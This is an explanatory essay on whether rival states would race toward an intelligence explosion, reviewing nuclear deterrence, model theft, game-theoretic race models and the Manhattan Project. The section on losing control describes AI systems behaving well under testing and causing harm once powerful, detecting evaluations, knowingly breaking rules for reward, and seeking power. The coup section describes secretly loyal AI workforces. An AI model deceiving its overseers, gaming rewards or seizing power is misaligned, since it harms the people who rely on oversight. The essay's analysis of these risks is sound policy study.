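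### Growth and health

A government that doesn't want to dominate others might still want an intelligence explosion for its other benefits. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* mentions medicine that greatly extends healthy life, better tools for cooperation between people, and enough wealth for everyone to live better than billionaires do now. In its model, total research effort must grow about 600-fold over ten years to fit a century of technological progress into a decade. Research effort grows ten-millionfold even in the paper's conservative scenario, in which AI has matched human researchers but there is no software feedback.

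Wealth is also a source of national power. *AI and International Security* (Pruet, Makanju and colleagues, 2026), an OpenAI paper that draws on interviews with senior national security leaders, lists the resources behind national power as one of the main things AI could change, alongside military force and a state's understanding of its situation. Aschenbrenner finds growth of tens of percent a year plausible once robots can do physical work. After a decade, an economy growing at 30% a year would be almost 14 times as large, while one growing at 3% would be about a third larger. If two countries started with economies of the same size and grew at these rates, one economy would be about ten times the size of the other by the end of the decade.

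The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *On MAIM and Superintelligence Strategy* that in that world, the amount of AI a country could run would determine its economic strength, much as its labour force does today. A government with plenty of chips and electricity would have more to gain than one without them.

AI might speed up mathematics and computer science enormously, but new drugs would arrive more slowly because trials have to wait for patients' bodies to respond. Slower progress could deliver most of the same cures and wealth, so the main benefit of an intelligence explosion is that people would get them sooner. That matters a great deal to someone with a fatal disease, but it is a weaker reason for a government to run a serious risk of catastrophe, because people would lose some years of benefits by waiting and could lose all of them in a catastrophe.

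### Would superintelligence defeat nuclear weapons?

Aschenbrenner thinks an intelligence explosion would probably let a country overcome a rival's nuclear deterrent. He says better sensors could find submarines and mobile missile launchers, millions of tiny drones could sabotage weapons before anyone noticed, and robot factories could build thousands of interceptors for each enemy missile.

The political scientist James Fearon doubts all of this in his chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025). He says that to conquer a nuclear power safely, an attacker must either destroy its weapons in one strike or have a nearly perfect defence against them. A disarming strike has to work against submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and hidden stores at once. Thousands of uncertain steps have to go right, and nobody can test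 the whole plan beforehand.

An attacker would need near-perfect reliability against each weapon to destroy an enemy's whole arsenal. If the enemy has 200 weapons and the attacker has a 99% chance of destroying each one independently, the chance of destroying them all is only 13%. At 99.9% per weapon, it rises to 82%, which leaves nearly a one-in-five chance of losing at least one city. Real failures wouldn't be independent, since one broken sensor network might let many weapons survive, so the real odds are harder to estimate.

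Fearon thinks defence is no easier. A threatened state could use missiles that change course at random, add decoys, or smuggle small nuclear devices into its enemy's cities. Drugs, he notes, get across borders despite great efforts to stop them. Russia is already developing a nuclear-powered torpedo, Poseidon, that missile defences can't stop.

Even enormous economic growth might not enable a country to conquer others. North Korea has 7% of America's population and a tiny economy, yet its nuclear weapons make it quite safe from invasion. Fearon compares major wars before nuclear weapons to wrestling matches, which depend on size, strength and skill. Conflicts between nuclear powers are more like auctions, in which each side bids by accepting a greater risk of nuclear war, and the side that cares more can outbid a stronger opponent.

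Fearon deliberately includes superintelligence in his argument, although he questions whether anyone can usefully define something so far beyond our understanding. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) reply that a threat isn't improbable just because it is hard to conceive of. They suggest that people trying to guess whether superintelligence could disarm a nuclear power may be like gorillas trying to guess how humans would defeat them. This is a fair reason not to rule out a successful disarming strike, but it gives a leader no reason to expect one.

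Time is a more specific problem for Fearon's argument. If the leader makes ten years of progress in military technology in one year, its rival has to recognise each new threat and build a response within months. But some responses use old technology, and a nervous government could prepare them in advance. The leader also needs time to build factories and train troops before its own forces can use new weapons.

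A government would therefore be unwise to count on disarming a nuclear rival, but it could still gain a good deal. Fearon accepts that early use of AI might help a state take or hold disputed territory, such as in a Chinese attack on Taiwan. His reassurance applies only to countries with nuclear weapons. Most governments have none and would have to rely on allies.

### Could the leader keep its lead?

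A government gains less from a lead in AI if others can steal the models behind it. In *Against racing to AGI* (2025), Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum describe a five-level scale of computer security, where the top level means being able to withstand a determined attack by a well-resourced state. Observers generally place AI companies at level two or three, and reaching level four or five would take much longer than a few months. A state that stole a finished model would skip the work of training it. Rivals can also train their own models on the answers of a model that is legally available to them.

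Aschenbrenner has the same worry, which is why he wants the government to lock down the laboratories. He says a thief who took fewer precautions might even get through the intelligence explosion first. A reply to him, *An AI Manhattan Project is Not Inevitable*, questions whether there is any difficult step that Washington could keep China from repeating. A few engineers at its author's start-up took only a few months to build effective "cognitive scaffolding", the software around a model that helps it carry out tasks. Getting enough chips is a better candidate for such a step, since a stolen model is of little use without the hardware to run many copies.

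It's also unclear how large a lead in AI a country would need to dominate another. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum imagine AI passing through numbered levels of capability. AI at level 30 might allow its owner to dominate a country with AI at level 15, but perhaps not one at level 29. They also mention a view, based on the history of earlier general-purpose technologies, that military strength depends mainly on having many important weapons and that countries are slow to turn new technology into military dominance.

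They admit that none of this is conclusive. AI might improve defences against hackers, and secret improvements in algorithms could build on each other until nobody else could catch up. Still, if a rival stole its AI, a government that raced would have taken all the risks of moving fast and would have to share the benefits.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum sum up their case in a table of payoffs. In the version that favours racing, a country gets 4 if it races alone, 3 if both countries hold back, 2 if both race, and 0 if only the other one races. Racing is the better choice whatever the rival does. They then lower the payoff for a mutual race from 2 to 1, because of the dangers, and the payoff for racing alone from 4 to 3, because a decisive advantage is doubtful. With these changes, a country gains nothing by racing against a rival that holds back.

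The numbers are only meant to rank the outcomes, but the conclusion depends on two of them being exactly tied at 3. For a leader slightly more hopeful about the prize, racing would again be the better choice. The paper also takes no position on whether a country should race if it is certain that its rival will race regardless. Its argument is most persuasive to a leader who thinks the rival's behaviour can still be influenced.

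### Losing control after winning

A government gains a decisive advantage from AI only if it controls that AI. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum use this point against the claim that an intelligence explosion would produce a national winner. The faster AI improves, the less time people have to keep it under control, so an intelligence explosion may leave a government without control of the AI, and therefore without the advantage.

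Shulman and Armstrong explain that giving AI systems more computing power lets them work faster or in greater numbers, which speeds up progress but leaves people unable to supervise the work in detail. At such speeds the systems must make decisions in many kinds of situations without asking anyone, which makes their behaviour harder to predict. A system might also behave well during tests, when it is weak, and cause great harm once it has become powerful. It could do this without hating anyone, because more resources and better protection against interference are useful for almost any goal.

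Some evidence suggests that current systems have milder versions of these problems. Training can reward an AI system for doing what its trainers want without showing why it does it, and Rendall and colleagues note that frontier systems can often tell when someone is testing them and sometimes change their behaviour. They also cite reports on a 2026 hacking incident involving OpenAI and the AI platform Hugging Face as evidence that AI systems will knowingly break rules to get a reward. Defeating a government would take far more than this, and nobody has a reliable estimate of how likely an AI system is to do it.

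Racing also leaves less time for safety research. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that if a race doubles the speed of progress, researchers have half as long to study each generation of AI before a stronger one replaces it. Tests for dangerous abilities lose much of their value too, because developers in a race are less willing to stop when a test reveals a danger.

Even AI that does what its owners intend would leave a government with other dangers. The paper lists misuse by whoever controls the AI, preventive war, a series of disruptions that ends in collapse, and a gradual transfer of power as people rely on AI for more and more decisions. Suppose these four dangers and loss of control each had an independent 5% chance of causing a catastrophe. The combined chance would be about 23%, and solving the control problem completely would lower it only to about 19%. The percentages are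 made up, and the dangers may well be linked, but the example shows how a government could be right to trust its engineers to control AI and still face a substantial risk of catastrophe.

Aschenbrenner argues that a comfortable lead gives a government time to work on safety. It could, but only if the government used the time for that. Rendall and colleagues object that he takes for granted that Washington would make safety a priority and that China would let it get so far ahead.

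### A threatened rival might start a war

A government that expects its rival to gain complete dominance next year has a reason to act this year. Astral Codex Ten's *My Takeaways From AI 2027* compares this to the Soviet Union hearing that America was about to get nuclear weapons and having to choose between surrendering and trying something desperate. *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, from the AI policy research institute IAPS, considers the premise that China would expect near-total disempowerment if only the United States had superintelligence, meaning that the Communist Party would lose power or China would no longer be a great power.

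It is uncertain whether such fears would lead to an attack, and Rendall and colleagues give several reasons for doubt. Leaders who have never seen superintelligence are likely to dismiss it as science fiction. An attack might fail to destroy the rival's AI programme, and both leading countries have nuclear weapons. But the United States risked nuclear war in the Cuban missile crisis, and Rendall and colleagues think a government might do so again if it could clearly see that its rival's AI was going through an intelligence explosion. A race would also make the existing dispute over Taiwan more dangerous, because Taiwan makes a large share of the world's advanced chips.

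Fearon thinks a planned nuclear first strike is unlikely, and worries more about each side fearing the other's first strike during a crisis. If he is right about nuclear deterrence, a rival would have little reason to panic. But leaders act on what they believe, as Karl Mueller argues in the same collection, and they may not believe Fearon. The danger of war would then grow with the apparent size of the prize. Anyone who tells Washington that superintelligence could disarm China is giving Beijing a reason to prevent it. (Sabotage would be a less drastic response than war, if it worked.)

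### Losing power at home

Leaders also have to worry about people on their own side. Aschenbrenner thinks that if private companies develop superintelligence, one of their chief executives might be able to overthrow the American government. But Christiano argued in Grace's reading group that a company with a dominant economic position would be more likely to have its assets seized by force than to seize everyone else's. His argument is convincing if the government notices in time and still has the stronger force, but less so if the company's AI already runs the computers the army depends on.

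Taking over the company wouldn't remove the danger either, because it would replace one possible rival outside the state with several inside it. A coup normally needs many people to cooperate, and soldiers can refuse to shoot, but an AI workforce loyal to one person could take their place. Fearon cites research by Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar on coups in which the leader of an AI project, a head of state or military officials use such a workforce. The loyalty could be secret, so a president might appear to command a system that an official or engineer actually controlled.

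This threat gives rulers a selfish reason for caution. It also gives the public less reason to want a race. Fearon remarks that racing for AI wouldn't make much sense if it gave its owner almost unlimited power, because no system of accountability would be secure enough for people to trust even their own leaders with it.

A government could also lose control to the AI itself without any revolt. Officials might hand over decisions one at a time, because the AI makes each one faster or better, until they can no longer take them back. They would still hold office but have little influence over what the state did.

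### Would autocrats and elected leaders weigh this differently?

An autocrat has an additional reason to want superintelligence. Dictators have always needed soldiers, police and officials who might turn against them. Aschenbrenner thinks that robotic forces programmed for perfect obedience, along with AI that checks every citizen for disloyalty, could remove nearly every historical threat to a dictator's rule. Shulman and Armstrong also mention permanent totalitarianism as a possible result of a national monopoly. An elected leader who respects the constitution can't gain anything comparable, because elections will remove them from office anyway.

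But an autocrat also has more to lose, because a dictator who falls from power may be imprisoned or killed, while a defeated president usually just leaves office. Autocrats also tend to distrust any centre of power they don't control, and an AI system that nobody fully understands would be especially worrying. Aschenbrenner accepts that the Chinese Communist Party might see AI as a threat and regulate it heavily, but he wouldn't count on that.

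Given these incentives, an autocrat would probably prefer to develop AI slowly under tight political control, and would abandon caution mainly if a foreign rival seemed close to winning. An elected leader might be less afraid of losing power but under more pressure from voters, investors and companies that want growth now. Critics can challenge that leader openly, unless the government makes the subject secret because of a race. These predictions are inferred mostly from motives, and no leader of either kind has yet faced the choice. Differences between individual leaders may matter more than the type of government.

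### Why a leader might still accept the danger

The odds of disaster are uncertain, while the benefits are easier to imagine. In a 2023 survey cited by Rendall and colleagues, 40% of AI researchers put the chance of power-seeking AI by 2043 at 50% or more, so a leader can find respectable experts on either side. There is little historical precedent to go on. Scientists on the Manhattan Project considered whether a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere but concluded that this was extremely improbable. Shulman and Armstrong note that we therefore don't know whether leaders would give up a decisive military advantage to avoid a larger risk of global catastrophe.

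Short terms of office might encourage risk-taking, since a leader can claim credit for growth and leave a successor to deal with the consequences. This incentive is weaker if the explosion is fast. In the calculation by Chan and colleagues, progress reaches ten times today's pace after about 17 months, so the benefits and any disaster could both arrive within one presidential term.

The winner would also get most of the benefits, while everybody would share the risk of an accident. Shulman and Armstrong treat this difference as central. A president who cared only about Americans, who are about 4% of the world's people, would ignore about 96% of the deaths in a catastrophe that killed everyone, but Americans would be in just as much danger. With most kinds of pollution, a country can send much of the harm abroad, but here it would suffer the full disaster. Selfishness alone is therefore a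 poor explanation for a government taking the risk.

Optimism about control probably explains more. Suppose each of two governments believes that its own project has a 5% chance of ending in catastrophe and its rival's has a 20% chance. Each could then believe that winning would make the world safer, though at most one of them can be right about whose project is safer. Shulman and Armstrong argue that the governments most optimistic or careless about the risk would also be more likely to take the lead, so the government whose judgement matters most may be one of the worst at judging the risk.

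A leader might even knowingly accept a high risk. Rendall and colleagues quote a warning by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang that officials could tolerate a double-digit percentage chance of losing control if the alternative were falling behind a rival. Suppose a leader values victory at 100, life under a dominant rival at 20 and catastrophe at 0. If the leader is sure that racing would bring either victory or catastrophe, and that holding back would let the rival win without an accident, racing looks worthwhile up to an 80% chance of catastrophe. If the leader values life under the rival at 90, the limit falls to 10%.

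The limit also falls if the rival would hold back. A leader who scores a world without a winner at 90 would then refuse to race at any risk above 10%, however bad life under the rival would be. The rival's intentions therefore matter a great deal, and a government can influence them. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that a country that starts racing makes its opponent more likely to race too, so a leader who starts out of fear of a race may cause one.

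## Do models of rival states predict a race or a pause?

Models of rival states can predict a race, a pause, or that either could happen, depending mostly on how likely and how bad the governments think a catastrophe would be. In Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's payoff table, two small changes to the numbers removed the reason to race against a rival that holds back. Other researchers have tried to derive such numbers from assumptions about risk, speed and the value of winning.

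### The prisoner's dilemma and the trust game

A payoff table lists what each player gets from every combination of choices. An outcome is stable, or a Nash equilibrium, if neither player can do better by changing only its own choice. A stable outcome can still be terrible for both players.

In the prisoner's dilemma, police question two suspects separately. Each does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does, so both betray, although both would be better off if both stayed silent. People who think a race is unavoidable usually have this game in mind. In the trust game, also known as a stag hunt or coordination game, each side wants to hold back if the other does, but would rather race than be the only one holding back. Here are the possible outcomes ranked from one government's point of view, with 4 the best:

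| | Prisoner's dilemma | Trust game |
|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 3 | 4 |
| It races alone | 4 | 3 |
| Both race | 2 | 2 |
| Only its rival races | 1 | 1 |

The prisoner's dilemma and the trust game differ only in whether a government would rather race alone than have both sides pause. In the prisoner's dilemma it would, so a race is the only stable outcome. A mutual pause is also stable in the trust game, where the obstacle to pausing is each side's fear that the other will cheat.

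Governments prefer a mutual pause to a mutual race in both games, so a leader's call for everyone to slow down doesn't show which game they are in. It is more informative to ask whether the leader would stop if certain that the rival had stopped. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) recounts that Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, was asked in January 2026 whether he would advocate a pause if he knew that every competitor would pause too. He said, "I think so." A player in a trust game would answer the same way, but Hassabis risked nothing by saying so, and he runs a company, not a state.

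### Cutting safety to win

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability drawn at random between 0 and a maximum, μ, and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is also its chance of avoiding disaster, so a team that wins with a safety level of 0.6 has a 40% chance of causing one.

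Success is worth 1 to the winning team, and a disaster is worth 0 to every team. If a rival team succeeds, the outcome is worth 1 minus the enmity between the teams, so at the maximum enmity of 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

The paper finds the stable outcome for teams that know nobody's capability, only their own, or everyone's. With μ at 2, its formulas give these chances of disaster:

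| | Know nobody's capability | Know only their own | Know everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, enmity 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Two teams, enmity 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| Five teams, enmity 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

In Armstrong and colleagues' 2013 model, more teams and more enmity between them raise the risk of disaster, as you would expect. More surprisingly, so does giving the teams more information. A team that learns it is weak has a reason to cut precautions to improve its chance of winning. If teams can also see each other's capability, the leader cuts its precautions whenever the second team is close behind. Teams that don't know their own strength can't respond in either way. Armstrong and colleagues thought this was close to the real situation at the time, when organisations knew what resources they had but not how hard AI would be to build.

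However, when enmity is low and capability matters little, teams that know everyone's capability can be safer than teams that know only their own. Teams that know no one's capability, not even their own, are never less safe than either.

The teams in this model learn about capability, make a single choice, and can't respond to one another afterwards. The result is therefore not an argument against inspections, which could let a government see its rival stop and respond. In *Racing to Ruin*, two developers decide over time when to stop for good. If each sees immediately when the other stops, no stable outcome takes them past a certain level of danger, because each knows that if it stops, the other will see this and stop too. If they find out slowly enough, a race that continues until disaster is also stable.

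Faster detection doesn't always help, though, if each developer also suspects that the other may be a fanatic who will never stop. At moderate levels of trust, it can tempt a developer to wait until its rival has stopped, which undermines an early halt. Once detection is fast enough, an early halt becomes stable again. Fudenberg and Koh wrote the model for companies but say it may also apply to competition between the United States and China.

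### When catastrophe is worse than defeat

At maximum enmity, the teams in *Racing to the Precipice* fear a disaster no more than a rival's success. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, allow catastrophe to be much worse than defeat, and ask when a pause would serve a state's own interests. Two states, a frontrunner and a laggard, each choose once between racing towards superintelligence and pausing. The outcome depends on four quantities:

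- The capability gap, Δ, is the frontrunner's lead in things like computing power, research and wealth.
- The winner's advantage, W, runs from 0 to 1. A safe win is worth 1 and a safe loss is worth 1 − W, so at W = 1 the loser gets nothing.
- The cost of uncontrolled superintelligence, C, is how bad a catastrophe would be, compared with a safe win worth 1. It falls on both states and can be greater than 1.
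- Technological uncertainty, σ, is how unsure everyone is about what it takes to build superintelligence. When it is high, a lead or a sprint does less to decide who wins.

In Roussel and colleagues' model, a state that races and wins has a 15% chance of causing a catastrophe. A state that pauses won't cause one if it wins, but it is less likely to win. They base the 15% on surveys of AI researchers, in which the median estimate for human extinction is often around 5%, but 38% to 51% of respondents see at least a 10% chance of some comparable disaster. The figure is an educated guess, because the surveys asked about advanced AI in general, not about how much danger a race would add.

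The model has four possible results, which the paper calls worlds:

- In Safe Harmony, both states pause, because catastrophe would be so costly that racing isn't worth it.
- In Preemption, both race, and no other outcome is stable. The prisoner's dilemma belongs here.
- In Trust, a mutual race and a mutual pause are both stable.
- In Subversion, the frontrunner pauses and the laggard races, hoping to overtake it.

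The paper's appendix derives the values of C at which each state changes its mind. Let L be a state's chance of losing if both states make the same choice, and let B be 0.15/σ, which measures how much a sprint helps. If its rival pauses, a state pauses too when

C ≥ (W / 0.15) × (1 − e^(−B)) × L − 1.

If its rival races, it still pauses when

C ≥ (0.85 × W / 0.15) × (e^B − 1) × L − 1.

With W at 1 and σ at 0.1, the formulas give these ranges of C for three sizes of lead:

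| Frontrunner's chance of winning if both choose alike | Both race | Race or pause | Only the laggard races | Both pause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | below 1.6 | 1.6 to 8.9 | never | above 8.9 |
| 73% | below 2.8 | 2.8 to 4.3 | never | above 4.3 |
| 88% | below 1.4 | never | 1.4 to 3.6 | above 3.6 |

The formulas in Roussel and colleagues' paper only partly support their claim that the temptation to sprint is greatest when the states are evenly matched. Evenly matched states can stay stuck in a race at values of C as high as 8.9, but a mutual pause is also stable from 1.6 upwards. If one state has a moderate lead, a mutual pause isn't stable until C reaches 2.8, because the state behind has more to gain from a sprint. If the lead is large, the leading state will pause on its own at fairly modest values of C, and the obstacle to a mutual pause is then the state behind.

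A smaller prize makes a pause easier, and nuclear deterrence and theft may make the real prize smaller than it looks. For evenly matched states, lowering W to 0.7 reduces the two thresholds from 1.6 and 8.9 to about 0.8 and 5.9. Doubling σ to 0.2 has a larger effect, reducing the thresholds to about 0.8 and 2.2. A state that sprints alone then wins 68% of the time instead of 82%.

Even if both states observe the "moratorium" in this model, one of them eventually builds superintelligence safely and wins. This is closer to pacing than to a lasting halt. A state might value a halt quite differently if it expected everyone to be left without superintelligence.

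### A worked example

A simpler game shows where such thresholds come from. It uses the payoffs from Roussel and colleagues, but the probabilities and arithmetic are illustrative and aren't from any of the papers. A safe win is worth 1, a safe loss 1 − W and a catastrophe −C. Each state that races adds an independent 15% risk of catastrophe, so the risk is about 28% if both race. If both states make the same choice, each has an even chance of winning. A state that races alone wins 90% of the time.

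With W = 1, each state can expect the following:

- 0.5 if both pause
- 0.765 − 0.15C if it races alone (an 85% chance of avoiding catastrophe, times a 90% chance of winning, minus the expected cost of catastrophe)
- 0.085 − 0.15C if only its rival races
- 0.361 − 0.2775C if both race

| | C = 1 | C = 2 | C = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both pause | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| It races alone | 0.62 | 0.47 | 0.32 |
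| Only its rival races | −0.07 | −0.22 | −0.37 |
| Both race | 0.08 | −0.19 | −0.47 |

At C = 1, each state does better by racing whatever its rival does, so the game is a prisoner's dilemma. At C = 3, each does better by pausing whatever its rival does. At C = 2, the states are in a trust game, in which each does best by copying the other.

Racing alone beats a mutual pause if 0.765 − 0.15C exceeds 0.5, so C must be below about 1.77. Joining a rival's race beats pausing if C is below about 2.17. Between those values, both a mutual race and a mutual pause are stable. If W is only 0.5, the thresholds fall to about 0.38 and 0.58.

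Those pairs of numbers express the same rule. Racing stops being the best choice in every case once the gap in value between defeat and catastrophe reaches about 1.77 times the gap between victory and defeat. The leader described earlier valued victory at 100, life under a dominant rival at 20 and catastrophe at 0. The ratio of the gaps is 20 to 80, or 0.25, so racing is the best choice. If the leader instead valued life under the rival at 90, the ratio would be 90 to 10, or 9, and pausing would be best.

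Within the trust range, a state's choice depends on how much it trusts its rival to pause. At C = 2, it should pause if it thinks there is at least a 38% chance that the rival will pause. That threshold is 90% at C = 1.8 and about 15% at C = 2.1.

The trust range is much narrower here than in the model by Roussel and colleagues, where it runs from 1.6 to 8.9 for evenly matched states. In their model only the winner's precautions matter, so a second, evenly matched racer raises the risk of catastrophe only from about 12% to 15%. In the worked example, a second racer raises it from 15% to about 28%, which gives a state a good reason to stay out even after its rival has started.

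Conitzer (2026), in *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?*, examines this difference in a game where two players each decide whether to start recursive self-improvement. Starting it is worth 1 to that player and causes expected damage r to both. If the damage from two processes adds up, r = 3/4 gives a prisoner's dilemma, while at r = 3/2 neither player should start, whatever the other does. If a second process adds no further damage, r = 3/2 instead gives a trust game, in which a player whose rival has already started may as well get the benefits too.

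Conitzer compares this to two tenants sharing a house that may be extremely flammable. Neither would light candles if they lived there alone, but if the other is lighting them anyway, there is little point in sitting in the dark. The best explanation Conitzer can think of for their situation is habit, because both had safely burned small candles for years before large ones replaced them. Governments used to letting companies push ahead with AI could reach a similar position in much the same way.

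Which version is more realistic depends on why AI might escape control. If nobody knows how to align a superintelligence, a second project adds little risk, since the first would probably lose control of its AI anyway. If the main danger is a careless mistake by one team, two projects are considerably more dangerous than one.

### Would a state want to race alone?

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) accept the assumptions behind the case for racing but argue that these assumptions are reasons not to race. If superintelligence could defeat any military, and governments know this, then the dangers of preventive war, loss of control and a domestic coup are greatest. Katzke and Futerman conclude that the superpowers are in a trust game.

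Katzke and Futerman illustrate their model with payoffs of 10 each for mutual restraint, 1 each for a mutual race, 2 for racing alone and 0 for holding back while the rival races. (Their table swaps the 2 and the 0, which contradicts their text and would make restraint the best choice whatever the rival did.) With these payoffs, a state should hold back if it thinks there is more than about an 11% chance that its rival will. This is why they think that checks on compliance could be good enough even if they were far from perfect.

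But they chose the payoffs, and their argument doesn't quite establish them. It shows that both states would prefer no race to a race, which is also true in a prisoner's dilemma. In a trust game, each state must also prefer mutual restraint to racing *alone*. A state with no competitor could spend more time on safety, so it would avoid some of the dangers they describe, though perhaps not an attack or a coup.

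One of their examples shows how a state might race despite a serious risk. In it, the United States thinks it has a 90% chance of controlling superintelligence. It also thinks there is a 20% chance that China will build superintelligence if the United States holds back, and it considers Chinese dominance as bad as losing control. It therefore accepts a 10% risk to human survival to avoid a 20% risk of Chinese dominance. If it put the chance of China going ahead below 10%, it would hold back.

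Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, take no side on which game it is and give a condition instead. The first country to develop AGI gets A and the other gets B. If either country accelerates, both pay a cost c. A country that doesn't accelerate has a chance x of beating one that does. The result is a prisoner's dilemma if

(0.5 − x) × (A − B) > c.

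The left side is what a country gains by accelerating alone, which is the improvement in its odds multiplied by the size of the prize. If A is 1, B is 0 and x is 0.1, that gain is 0.4. The game is then a prisoner's dilemma if the cost is below 0.4 and a trust game if it is higher. However high the cost, a country does better to accelerate if its rival does, because in the model a second accelerating country adds nothing to the danger.

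*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, an August 2026 forum post by a philosophy teacher, assumes that a pause is a real halt and that nothing changes afterward. Racing while the rival pauses is then attractive only if the chance of doom is low enough. If doom is nine times as bad as winning is good, the limit is 10%. The harm of losing to the rival doesn't affect this limit, because a rival that has stopped can't win.

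The post is partly a reply to Aschenbrenner, who argued that any arms-control arrangement would be "extremely unstable" because a country could break out of it too easily. Fear of a breakout still matters in a trust game, because the worse defeat would be, the surer a government must be that its rival has stopped. But this fear gives the government a reason to want good inspections, not to cheat on a rival it knows is complying.

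### More than one decision and more than two choices

These games allow each state a single decision, while real governments can watch and respond to each other. Abraham and colleagues also consider a repeated game, in which each round has probability p of passing without AGI, and both countries earn ordinary returns from AI until it arrives. If countries can't respond to past moves, restraint lasts only if its ordinary returns exceed those from accelerating alone by enough to outweigh the temptation of the prize. The model multiplies that temptation by (1 − p)/p, which is about 0.11 when p is 0.9, 1 when p is 0.5, and 4 when p is 0.2. So restraint becomes much harder to maintain as AGI gets closer.

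Each state can also threaten to accelerate permanently if the other accelerates once. This makes restraint easier, but the threat only works if it can still be carried out later. Shulman and Armstrong pointed out in 2011 that if a state broke a treaty by secretly starting an intelligence explosion, it might become strong enough to withstand any later punishment.

Governments can also choose to slow down without stopping. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model two companies that can each choose any speed from zero to a maximum, while safety research advances at a steady rate. Danger appears only once the more advanced company gets ahead of safety research. In the pacing strategy, a company that is behind races to catch up, and the leader eventually waits for its rival or for safety research. If the companies are level and not ahead of safety research, they advance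 together at the speed of that research.

The results follow the same pattern as those of the simpler games. Of racing and pacing, only racing is stable when the danger is low, both are stable when it is moderate, and only pacing is stable when it is high. Faster safety research and more patience favour pacing, but a race can remain stable even if safety research moves almost as fast as a full sprint. Pacing is harder if companies can hide new models for a while, because a cheater can build a larger lead before anyone responds.

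Cooperation looks less likely when a model allows sabotage. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, finds that the United States and China would both grow fastest by cooperating, yet each has an incentive to sabotage the other. The chance of a superweapon or a preemptive strike makes the rivalry even less stable. Cooperation could become possible once the model includes existential risks that accumulate over time.

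### Governments that disagree about the risk

In these models, each state is a single decision-maker with one set of goals. Real states contain companies, ministries, armed forces and politicians that may want different things. Roussel and colleagues acknowledge this, noting that an American president's party must consider the next election, which may reward choices that harm the country in the long run. A president might see the situation as a trust game while a company in the same country sees it as a prisoner's dilemma.

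Most of the models also give both sides the same estimate of the risk, and a great deal depends on that. Here are the thresholds in the worked example, with W = 1, if governments believe that each racer adds a different amount of danger:

| Believed risk from each racer | Racing always best if C is below | Pausing always best if C is above |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 7.1 | 7.5 |
| 15% | 1.77 | 2.17 |
| 30% | 0.43 | 0.83 |

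Suppose both governments put C at 2, but one thinks that each racer adds a 15% risk and the other thinks it adds 5%. The more optimistic government will race whatever the other does. The more worried one would have joined a mutual pause, but since its rival will race, it prefers to race too. They race even though they want the same things, because one of them is less worried. If both believed the risk was 30%, both would pause.

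This calculation uses the risk a government perceives, not the actual risk, so a government that wrongly believes the risk is 5% will race just as readily as one that is right. Governments may also disagree about who is ahead. Rendall and colleagues note that nobody can count AI capability the way they can count planes or missiles, and that tests of it are often inaccurate.

Roussel and colleagues argue that leaders increasingly fear uncontrolled AI, which would make a pause more likely. They cite a 2023 open letter calling for a six-month halt, which gathered more than 30,000 signatures, and a poll in which 61% of Americans said that AI poses risks to humanity. They also cite the declaration that 28 countries signed at the first AI safety summit in 2023, and the government safety institutes that followed. This is good evidence that governments are considering AI's risks, but weaker evidence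 that leaders now fear a catastrophe more than losing the race, since signing a declaration or founding an institute is a much smaller sacrifice than giving up a lead.

People also may not respond to risk as these models assume. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) had pairs of volunteers choose repeatedly between safe and unsafe development. A safe choice moved a player forward one step and an unsafe choice one and a half, but unsafe choices also raised the player's chance of a setback at the end. The maximum chance was 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

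Players took the unsafe option about as often when the maximum risk was 90% as when it was 60%, and their general attitude to risk didn't predict their choices. Their rival's last move was a better predictor, as the odds of a player making an unsafe move nearly doubled in the round after the rival made one. Players who had fallen behind also tended to take more risks. However, the players were volunteers rather than governments, the setback hit only the player who had taken the risks, and Fernández Domingos and Han found these patterns only after their planned tests had found no effect. But if leaders react in the same way, seeing a rival pause might slow a race more than another warning about the danger.

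## What did states do with earlier dangerous technologies?

Leading states have usually built the dangerous technologies they expected to be decisive in war, and have given up ones they thought they could do without. These choices are better evidence about governments than experiments on volunteers, because real leaders made them with a great deal at stake. But there are few such cases, and none closely resembles the choice of whether to pursue an intelligence explosion.

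### The race against Germany

The United States built the atomic bomb mainly because scientists feared a German one. The German chemist Otto Hahn discovered in December 1938 that uranium atoms can split, and within five months the German war office had a secret project. As Ord (2022) recounts in *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb*, President Franklin Roosevelt backed American research after Albert Einstein and the physicist Leo Szilard wrote to him in 1939. But for most of the next three years, a badly run committee with little money made almost no progress. Its head, Lyman Briggs, received a British report on how to make a bomb and filed it without showing it to his scientists. The government committed seriously only after Mark Oliphant, an Australian physicist in the British programme, flew to the United States to find out why nobody had responded. Over the next three years,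 it spent more than a hundred times as much as it had in the previous three.

So a strong reason to race wasn't enough to start one. Somebody in authority also had to believe that the bomb was possible.

Germany had largely given up on building a bomb. Its physicists never argued for a huge programme, the government lowered the priority of their work in 1942, and they never achieved a self-sustaining chain reaction. The Allied scientists didn't know this. Einstein said after the war that he would have done nothing if he had known Germany would fail. The physicist Joseph Rotblat left the Manhattan Project in late 1944, when he learned there was no German bomb to fear, but almost all his colleagues stayed. The project continued after Germany surrendered in May 1945, and in August the United States dropped two atomic bombs on Japan.

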